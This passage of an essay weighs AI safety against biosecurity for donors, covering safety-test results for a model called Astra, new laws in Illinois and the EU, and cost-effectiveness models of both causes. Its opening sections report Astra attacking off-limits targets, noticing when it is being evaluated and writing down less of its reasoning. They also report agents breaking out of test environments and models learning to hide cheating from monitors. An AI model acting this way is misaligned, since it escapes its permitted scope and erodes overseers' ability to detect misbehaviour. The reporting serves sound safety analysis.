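These are large improvements, but success on one test doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. The UK AI Security Institute built its own simulation of a hard cybersecurity task and found that Astra attacked off-limits targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the institute can't be sure that it would behave the same way in a real task.

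In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in these tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI tried to correct for this in its simulated coding tasks by leaving out every case in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this removes only the suspicions that a model wrote down, and Astra writes down less. OpenAI also relied on the models' reasoning to identify misbehaviour, so some of the improvement may come from Astra revealing less. That can't explain all of it, because other tests in the table measure what the models did.

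OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit. If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Laws in Illinois and Europe

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of large AI developers. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, but a company could still pass by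 following a weak one.

In Schweikert (2026), *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, an industry group objects that auditors will have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. This concern is reasonable and applies to anyone who has to decide whether an AI system is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times the maximum in Illinois.

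So far the EU has used its new powers to request information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about agents that had broken out of test environments. European commissioner Henna Virkkunen explained that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

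The law's scope is unclear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the law covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that it also applies if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the law doesn't cover the stage at which many of the 2026 break-ins happened.

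Neither law has a measured effect on risk. Illinois auditors haven't started work, and the EU has so far gained information, which might improve later decisions. A fall in reported incidents wouldn't prove that either law worked, because companies might not look as hard for incidents that could lead to a fine.

### Company pauses and promises

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It then paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work complied. The safeguards included model encryption and monitoring that alerts staff, who can stop a job. In this case, evidence of danger changed what a company did, but nobody can tell how many incidents the pause prevented, because no comparable company carried on without the safeguards.

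In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its unconditional pledge to pause. This could raise or lower risk. If rivals had carried on, a pause by Anthropic might have given the lead to a less careful company. But a conditional promise is easier to escape, particularly if the company decides whether the conditions apply. Other companies may also now feel freer to weaken their own promises.

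The change shows that a company can drop a voluntary pledge before the pledge is needed. If a company had a 20% chance of dropping its pledge each year, the pledge would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of lasting five years. Donors who fund campaigns for such pledges should reduce their estimate of the benefit accordingly.

### Why tractability is disputed

Todd writes that it is much harder to know whether work reduces AI risk than whether it reduces pandemic risk, and that people disagree radically about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Others, often at AI companies, expect developers to solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work. Most people in AI safety take a middle position. They hope to align today's models well enough that they can help make the next generation safe, and so on.

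Someone in the middle group would see the automated researchers as an early success for the plan, while someone who thinks the plan can't work might think they create false confidence that encourages companies to continue.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how false confidence could arise even if the AI systems doing alignment research are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. An AI system might make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and then produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next model is safe. This would be more dangerous than failing to find a solution, because people would not know that the research had failed.

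Errors could accumulate across generations. If each safety assessment had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that five in a row were right would be 59%. Using a hundred AI reviewers instead of one wouldn't help much if they all had the same blind spot. This objection is weaker for the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, which have public tests, than for the broader question of whether a model is safe to release.

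### How safety work could do harm

Alignment research can speed up AI development, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) treats the automated alignment study as an early example of AI systems training other AI systems. Agents that can propose, run and score alignment experiments might also run experiments that make models more capable.

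An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new safety method cuts that by a tenth, or 2 percentage points. Suppose the method also makes dangerous AI arrive three months earlier, and each month of preparation would have reduced the risk by half a point. Losing those three months adds 1.5 points back, so the method lowers the risk by only half a point overall. If AI arrived six months earlier, the lost time would add 3 points, and the method would raise the risk by 1 point overall. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for real projects.

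Correcting one kind of behaviour can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to behave more consistently can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. Similarly, penalising a model for writing about cheating might teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI wants training that makes reasoning easier to monitor without rewarding models for hiding it.

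Policies can backfire too. Auditing a company against its own framework gives it a reason to promise less, and penalties for incidents can discourage it from looking for them. These are reasons to design rules carefully, for example by protecting companies that report problems promptly, but they don't show that having no rules would be safer.

### Reasons to expect more progress

AI safety researchers can now study real systems and the failures that incidents have revealed. For example, OpenAI used what went wrong at Hugging Face to design its test of attacks on off-limits systems. This has made the field more like ordinary engineering, at least for failures that show up before they are catastrophic. Todd thinks many small improvements could together reduce the risk substantially. That depends largely on whether the improvements fail for different reasons, since ten safeguards that all relied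 on readable reasoning could become less effective together.

A small number of developers build the most capable systems, and the Illinois law probably covers only a handful. If a safety method worked and all of these developers adopted it, it would protect people worldwide without anyone having to distribute masks to tens of millions of workers. This possibility is a strong argument for AI safety, but it is weaker if developers have commercial reasons to refuse the method or if open-weight models soon catch up.

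Research is also becoming cheaper. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour in model use, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours, though the $128 excludes the chips used for training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an earlier study in which agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The same blog reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

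Cheap experiments help most where researchers can easily score the results. If capability is easier to measure than safety, AI researchers may improve capability faster, and the gap between the two could widen even as alignment research gets cheaper.

### What each field can test

Alignment methods are harder to test than respirators. An engineer can measure today how well a respirator keeps particles out of its wearer's lungs, using harmless particles of the right size on as many people as the budget allows. An alignment method has to make a system more capable than any that now exists behave well when it could do serious harm undetected. Nobody has such a system to test, so researchers test methods on weaker models and milder failures.

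The contrast isn't quite one between biosecurity and AI safety, because each field has some work that is easier to test.

| Measure | What people can test now | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator | How many particles get inside | Whether people receive it in time and keep it on |
| Wastewater sequencing | Whether it finds known pathogens | Whether it finds an unfamiliar one, and whether officials act |
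| Isolated test environment for AI agents | Whether today's agents get out | Whether more capable agents would |
| Alignment training | Whether a model misbehaves less on known tests | Whether a more capable model would behave well unobserved |

Respirators also leave important questions open, but people can investigate many of them in advance by running a distribution exercise or asking volunteers to wear masks for a week. For alignment training, the uncertainty is about whether it makes a model aligned.

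Better feedback makes later funding more effective. Suppose that three of ten proposed designs work. Without a test, a donor who divides the next dollar equally among all ten spends 30 cents on designs that work. With a reliable test, the donor can spend the whole dollar on those three. If a less reliable test passes the three good designs and three of the seven bad ones, a donor who divides the dollar equally among those six spends 50 cents on designs that work. Alignment tests are probably of this less reliable kind, and researchers can't yet measure how many bad methods pass them.

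## Cost-effectiveness models of the two causes

Donors have to choose before anyone knows how effective most of this work is, so several researchers have estimated what a dollar achieves by multiplying together the best available guesses. Their models use similar arithmetic but differ in which people they include and in their estimates of how large the risks are and how much a given sum reduces them.

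### The calculation they share

Suppose $1 billion would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. About eight billion people are alive, so the money would save 8 million lives in expectation, which means on average over all the ways events might turn out. That is $125 per life. In symbols, the cost of an expected life is

C ÷ (Δ × P)

where C is the money spent, Δ is the fall in the probability of the disaster, and P is the number of people it would kill. Donors know C, and in the case of extinction they know P. They have to guess Δ, and the result depends on it completely.

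| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $12.50 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | $125 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should prefer this project only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. Nobody could check afterwards whether the project had lowered the risk, because a world that survives a 1% risk looks the same as one that survives a 0.9% risk.

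### Present deaths and future people

Counting future people can reverse the ranking of two risks. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is twice as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction, because it means 16 million expected deaths rather than 8 million.

The two risks are equally bad if extinction also prevents one further generation of eight billion people, and extinction is worse if it prevents more lives than that. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, there would be 200 trillion future lives of 80 years each. A 0.1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 200 billion lives, which is 12,500 times the 16 million.

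This reversal assumes that humanity always recovers from losing a tenth of its people. If one in 20 such catastrophes led to permanent collapse, the 2% risk would include a 0.1% risk of losing the whole future, and the two causes would be about equal again. People who count future generations therefore need to know how likely survivors are to rebuild, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

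### Biosecurity against extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether money does more good against the worst biological threats or against ordinary ones. Their formula for the cost of a year of life is

C ÷ (N × L × R)

where N is the number of such events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the spending removes. C is $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of keeping the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank thought such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied that 20% to attacks as well, but assumed only 1% for extinction, because somebody trying to kill everyone would design a pathogen to defeat medicine.

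"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the risk of extinction in three ways. The first uses the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, taking the median estimate for natural pandemics as the low figure and the median for engineered ones as the high figure. The second starts from a study of accidents in research on enhanced influenza, scales it up to include misuse and laboratories outside the United States, and assumes that one resulting pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extrapolates from past attacks and wars, in which events that kill ten times as many people are roughly a third as common. If that pattern holds, about one terrorist attack in 70,000 would kill 5 billion people or more, and the paper assumes that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction.

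| Threat | Expected number in a century | Loss per event | Share of risk removed | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 100 | 1–10 lives | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Larger attack | 10 | 100–1,000 lives | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 lives | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
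| Extinction, from influenza research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, from past attacks and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

Even the highest cost estimate for extinction, $1,600 per life-year, is less than a hundredth of the lowest for a disaster. But nearly all of this advantage comes from counting future people. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and assume each has 50 years left, preventing extinction costs 25,000 times as much per life-year. The survey's range becomes about $3,100 to $125,000, and the influenza range $780,000 to $39 million.

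Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested something similar by discounting later benefits at 5% a year. This raised the survey's range to between $1,300 and $52,000, which is still competitive with medical spending in rich countries, and the influenza range to between $330,000 and $16 million, which is not. They still conclude that biosecurity money should go to the worst threats first. That conclusion holds when those threats are compared with small attacks, but it is less secure when they are compared with disasters, because the influenza range overlaps with the table's figures for disasters.

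The inputs that matter most have the weakest support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and no data show that a pattern found in attacks that killed tens or thousands continues up to billions. No measurement supports the 1% either. Snyder-Beattie's team now believes that its four pillars could at least halve the worst biological risks. If the whole plan cost $10 billion, each billion would remove 5% of the risk, compared with 0.004% in the 2017 model. Targeted defences should reduce the risk more than general health care does, but a 1,250-fold difference between two estimates that share an author shows how little the evidence constrains this input.

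### What a government should pay

A government can't easily base its budget on the interests of trillions of future people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and that voters would reject such sacrifices. They instead ask what the United States should spend under the rules it already uses for road safety and pollution.

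They begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and add 5% for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

or about 1.85% in a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of up to 9 billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

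Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they assume, lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

1. A fall of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
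3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass, even though the calculation ignores foreigners and smaller disasters. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

The 0.1 percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it by imagining 1,000 versions of the world, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. If the true reduction is below about 0.06 points, the programme costs more than it is worth. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would raise the benefit to over five times the cost, but would also mean that the measures remove more than a quarter of the decade's estimated risk.

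Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for biology and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. If each cause contributed half of the fall in risk, a dollar spent on AI would reduce risk about 30 times as much as a dollar spent on biology. Shulman and Thornley don't divide the benefit between the causes, so their calculation supports funding the whole package but can't be used to rank its parts.

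The biological part has a second justification that AI work lacks, and it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that figure, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

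In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. If AI is at least as dangerous, a comparable effort may be worthwhile.

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If x is the amount spent on safety, the remaining risk is

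(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the main case, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones also values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
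|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

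These percentages look too high, judging by Jones's own inputs. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 15.8% of it for ten years is about $134,000. Spending that much lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that this version, from March 2025, measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods. If both were in years, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, so the main case would justify no spending on selfish grounds.

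The case for heavy spending on AI safety would hold if the risk were larger. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With δ₀ at 5%, the first dollar spent would return about $2. The case therefore depends more on the size of the risk than it appears to in Jones's table.

Some of the benefit also counts as a biosecurity benefit. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that one of Jones's two worst cases is someone using an AI-engineered virus to kill everyone.

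### The same steps for both causes

None of these three models compares AI safety with biosecurity directly, but the forecasting tournament's medians allow a rough comparison. The table assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people and, purely as a placeholder, that $1 billion removes 1% of either risk.

| Forecasters | Cause | Expected deaths by 2100 | Cost per expected life |
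|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI | 312 million | $320 |
| Experts | Biology | 104 million | $970 |
| Superforecasters | AI | 44 million | $2,300 |
| Superforecasters | Biology | 15 million | $6,600 |

The two groups' estimates of each risk differ by a factor of about seven, but both groups expect about three times as many deaths from AI as from biology among people now alive. Superforecasters consider extinction from AI 32 times as likely as extinction from biology, but nearly all the deaths they expect from biology come from catastrophes that leave survivors. So if only people now alive count, superforecasters have much less reason to prioritise AI safety than their extinction forecasts imply.

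AI safety could easily lose its threefold lead. If $1 billion removed 10% of the biological risk and 1% of the AI risk, biosecurity would save a life for about $97 on the experts' figures, compared with $320 for AI safety. The 1% could also be far too high, because nobody has measured how much AI safety work reduces the risk. The $125 per life at the start of this section uses Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk and assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, so that low figure already depends on both a high risk and effective work.

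### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built the most elaborate model for comparing the two causes. In May 2026 it opened a fund that uses the model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The organisation compares funds including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund for AI safety and Sentinel Bio for biosecurity (Rethink Priorities, 2026).

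The model simulates each fund's effects thousands to millions of times, producing a range of outcomes. It then scores that range under 14 worldviews, each a set of answers to questions such as how much animals matter, how far ahead to count benefits, and how much to avoid gambles. Finally, it allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more money.

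The scores depend heavily on how far into the future a worldview counts value. A staff member explained that if a worldview gives full weight to people living more than 500 years from now, those people account for the vast majority of the value of preventing an existential catastrophe. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, therefore ignore everything after 100 years. Rethink Priorities (2023) found a similar problem in an earlier version of the model, where extreme values of a few deeply uncertain inputs mostly determined the long-run value of reducing existential risk.

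The comparison between AI and biology is fragile too. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that nobody knows how to divide extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and that small changes in the division can move significant portions of the money. The model also cuts the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, in case advanced AI makes that work irrelevant. Rethink Priorities got the figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. It applies the cut to biosecurity, though a staff member said a later version might treat biosecurity differently because masks would also protect people if an AI used pathogens. A smaller cut seems right for respirators and clean air.

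Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, whose fund it evaluates, but says it does its analyses independently. Donors can enter their own assumptions into the model, which makes it more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for settling who is right.

### If the danger never passes

Models that count future people usually assume that humanity will be safe once it gets through the present century or so. David Thorstad argues that without this assumption, a high estimate of current risk weakens the case for reducing that risk.

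Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, forever. Anyone who survives this century can then expect humanity to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. If a century is worth v, lowering this century's risk by Δ is worth

Δ × v ÷ r

If the risk per century, r, stayed at 17%, the figure Shulman and Thornley use for the next hundred years, humanity could expect to survive about six more centuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume 1.6 million years, or 16,000 centuries, which would require the risk to fall to roughly one in 16,000 per century. If the risk never fell, their estimate of the long-run benefits would be about 2,700 times too high.

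The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", after which better defences, wiser institutions or settlements in space will keep the risk low. This reply is stronger for AI than for biology, because people may have to get through the arrival of very capable AI only once, whereas the ability to engineer pathogens will remain. Safe AI might also lower other risks, although that is speculative. Rethink Priorities assumes a time of perils in its model but acknowledges this as a weakness, because the risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

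Thorstad's argument affects the comparison between the two causes as well as the totals. If eight billion people were born in each of the six centuries, AI would be about 11 times as harmful as biology on the superforecasters' figures. The ratio is three for present people and 32 for a very long future, so a donor who doubts that the danger will pass should favor AI less strongly than one who expects it to.

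### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying probabilities by payoffs can lead to strange conclusions. A project with one chance in a trillion of saving 200 trillion future lives would score the same as one certain to save 200 people. Anyone could justify almost any project by describing a large enough payoff, since nobody can tell one chance in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

Defenders reply that the main risks aren't tiny. Most of the estimates for AI, and the higher ones for biology, are between 1% and 10%. A single donation has a small effect, but so does one vote or one seat belt. Ignoring small chances would also make the value of a donation depend on how people group their gifts. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, $1 million lowers it by one in a million and $1,000 by one in a billion. Under a rule of ignoring anything below one in a million, a thousand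 people shouldn't give $1,000 each, but one person could give the same $1 million.

This reply works for a field with a well-supported chance of success, but it is weaker where that chance is little more than a guess. On the superforecasters' figures, removing 1% of the extinction risk from biology has about a one in a million chance of changing the future, compared with one in 26,000 for AI. A donor wary of small probabilities should therefore justify biosecurity mainly by the people it would save from catastrophes short of extinction. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by counting only present lives, and some of Rethink Priorities' worldviews reduce the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes. The 2.5% threshold is a judgement, and a different one would change the results.

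### Guesses that look precise

A figure such as $125 looks like a measurement even when one of its inputs is made up. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the cost of preventing extinction run from 12 cents to $1,600 per life-year, a range of about 13,000-fold, and they warn that the true risk could lie many orders of magnitude outside their estimates. The middle of that range is therefore not very informative on its own.

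Rethink Priorities replies that anyone who divides money between causes relies on the same guesses, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. The check on Jones's model, for example, found a mismatch of units that nobody could have found if the estimate had been an intuition. A model can also show which uncertainties don't matter. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's ranking of threats doesn't depend on the programme's $250 billion cost, because a cheaper programme with the same effects would improve every row of their table equally.

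### When to split a budget

Diminishing returns are the strongest reason for a large donor to fund both causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety is three times as important as biosecurity, that AI safety receives $200 million a year and biosecurity $40 million, and that each doubling of either budget solves the same additional share of that cause's problem. The next dollar does good in proportion to 3/200 in AI safety and 1/40 in biosecurity, so the donor should fund biosecurity first. After biosecurity has received about $27 million more, an extra dollar does equal good in either cause, and further money should be split three to one between AI safety and biosecurity. A donor with $100 million would therefore give $55 million to AI safety and $45 million to biosecurity.

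A donor with $1 million should give it all to biosecurity in this example, because such a small sum barely changes either field. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy applied this rule as a large donor. It compared work on early death, illness and poverty, and moved money between areas until the next dollar would do equal good in each.

Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason to split. If a dollar for AI safety has an even chance of producing ten units of good or none, and a dollar for biosecurity always produces four, a donor who wants the highest average should give everything to AI safety. Splitting makes sense for a donor who would accept a lower average to reduce the chance of achieving nothing. It also makes sense if small grants would show which kind of work succeeds, so that later grants can go to that work.

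Moral disagreement can justify splitting money between the two causes even when everyone accepts the same facts. If the superforecasters' estimates are right and a dollar removes ten times as large a share of the biological risk as of the AI risk, someone who counts only people alive today should prefer biosecurity by more than three to one, but someone who counts a very long future should prefer AI safety by about the same margin.

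A donor torn between these views could average them, but the long-future view would almost always determine the result, because its estimates are thousands of times larger. The donor could instead divide the budget between the views in proportion to how convincing each seems, or imagine a bargain between advocates of the two views. Rethink Priorities considers no single method correct and takes a weighted average of six. Its researchers argue that putting everything into one cause requires extremely high confidence in one's moral judgements, attitude to risk and estimates of what the money will do.

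## How advisers and funders choose between them

People who advise on careers and grants have to make recommendations without much of the evidence. 80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are somewhat less pressing than advanced AI, but probably not massively so. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI is a much larger danger, but she advises some people working on it to move to biosecurity. These positions are compatible because 80,000 Hours ranks the problems for people in general, while Cotra asks where one more person of a certain kind would help most.

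### How 80,000 Hours ranks them

80,000 Hours puts AI ahead on scale and on neglectedness, and biosecurity ahead on tractability. It knows of several concrete biosecurity measures that it thinks are very likely to reduce the risk. It also acknowledges that the danger from AI is more speculative, since pandemics have already killed on a large scale.

Todd describes how the organisation reached this ranking. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, because major pandemics arise every few decades and governments were doing little to prepare. In 2016 it asked what might be the next change as large as the Industrial Revolution, one that would shape the lives of all later generations. It chose AI. That year, a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

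The ranking therefore rests on two claims, that AI might cause a catastrophe and that it would influence the future even without one. Someone who accepts only the first claim should see a smaller gap between the two causes.

### The advice to switch

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra wrote that a number of generalists in effective altruism should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. By generalists she meant people who are good at operations, research, writing and getting things done. She argued that biosecurity has far fewer people and offers plenty of straightforward work, which is hard to find in AI outside technical research. She also thought the move could help morale, because people in AI policy often can't tell whether their work does any good, while someone who designs a better mask soon finds out whether it works.

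Cotra says she hasn't thought deeply about the subject. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the colleague whose estimate of biological risk she uses, was recruiting at the time, so her advice helped her own employer hire. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, agrees with her about people who get things done, but he also says he hasn't thought about it much, so his support adds little independent evidence.

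Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that when he worked at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk, nearly everyone there concentrated on AI. The wider biosecurity field was large, but very few people in it thought about the worst outcomes, and he believes fewer than 100 work full time on strategies that would address them. He thinks this neglect, together with how tractable the work is, can outweigh AI's greater importance.

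Tyler John makes a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum but asks for fewer people. John thinks the next three to five undecided entrepreneurial people should choose biosecurity, because it needs people who can take on and run a big project. AI safety, in John's view, has a greater need for specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy.

John is also more worried than Cotra about chatbots. He believes that attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply. He also expects restrictions on models and materials to fail, so he sees physical defences as the best hope. The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt that AI can supply what attackers lack, at least for models from mid-2025, because novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the core laboratory tasks. The case for stockpiling masks doesn't depend on AI helping attackers in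 this way, but stockpiling would be less urgent if it didn't.

John suspects that status and career prospects draw people towards AI. A commenter gave two other explanations, which John thought fair: worst-case biosecurity offers few ways in, largely because its practitioners are so secretive, and the case that biology threatens human existence is less compelling. If secrecy keeps good people out, biosecurity is neglected for a bad reason and a recruit is valuable, but if people stay away because they have judged the risk to be small, the small number of people in the field is not a reason to join.

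### How much more tractable biology must be

The three-factor framework turns Cotra's advice into a calculation. Let *r* be the risk, *n* the number of people already in the field and *t* the tractability. With logarithmic returns, the next person does more good in biosecurity if

*t*(biology) ÷ *t*(AI) > [*r*(AI) ÷ *r*(biology)] ÷ [*n*(AI) ÷ *n*(biology)]

Cotra puts existential risk at 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology, which makes the AI risk about 7 to 30 times as large. AI safety has about 1,000 researchers and worst-case biosecurity about 160 people, a ratio of 6.25. For her advice to hold, biology therefore has to be 1.1 to 4.8 times as tractable as AI, or twice as tractable at the midpoints of her ranges (25% and 2%).

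The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the risks, and with Snyder-Beattie's lower count of the people in biosecurity.

| Estimates of existential or extinction risk | AI ÷ biology | Break-even with 160 people in biosecurity | Break-even with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cotra, smallest gap | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Cotra, midpoints | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
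| Cotra, largest gap | 30 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 32 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Cotra's midpoints, with a tenth of the biological risk | 125 | 20 | 13 |

A break-even below 1 means that the next person should choose biosecurity even if it is somewhat less tractable than AI safety.

Biosecurity could plausibly be twice as tractable as AI safety, but this is unproven. It would mean, for example, that doubling the number of people working on each problem would remove half of the biological risk but only a quarter of the AI risk. Snyder-Beattie's team expects its Four Pillars plan to remove at least half of the biological risk, but this is only the team's judgement, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI safety.

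The last row of the table allows for David Thorstad's doubts about existential biological risk, which he repeated in a reply to Cotra's post. Snyder-Beattie responded there with the example of mirror life. If Thorstad is right and the true figure is a tenth of Cotra's or less, no plausible difference in tractability would justify her advice for someone who cares only about existential risk.

The headcount could also be misleading because it leaves out the many people in public health whose work would help a little in the worst case. If their combined help equaled that of another 840 full-time specialists, the two fields would be the same size, and biology would have to be 7 to 30 times as tractable. Cotra could fairly reply that hardly any of those people are stockpiling respirators for essential workers, so they haven't used up the opportunities she has in mind.

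The same arithmetic shows why she addresses only some generalists. If biology is three times as tractable as AI and her midpoints are right, the best division of the 1,160 people in the two fields would put about 225 in biosecurity. Around 65 people should therefore move there, after which the next person would do equal good in either field. If biology is only twice as tractable, the present division is already about right.

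### If AI shapes everything that follows

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, objected that comparing risks of catastrophe leaves out much of the reason to work on AI. People who influence how AI develops might also make the world better if it survives, or prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. He suggested, as a general rule, working on whatever will do most to determine the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

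Cotra replied that people who are moved by these considerations and suited to the work have a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she thinks the great majority of generalists in the field work on takeover or ordinary misuse, and that this work is fairly directly comparable to work on pandemics.

Her reply is right about what most of these people do, but part of Lifland's point applies to them too. Preventing a biological catastrophe preserves the long-term future only if AI then goes well. If the AI risk is 25%, the biological risk is 2% and the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is

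0.75 × 0.98 = 73.5%

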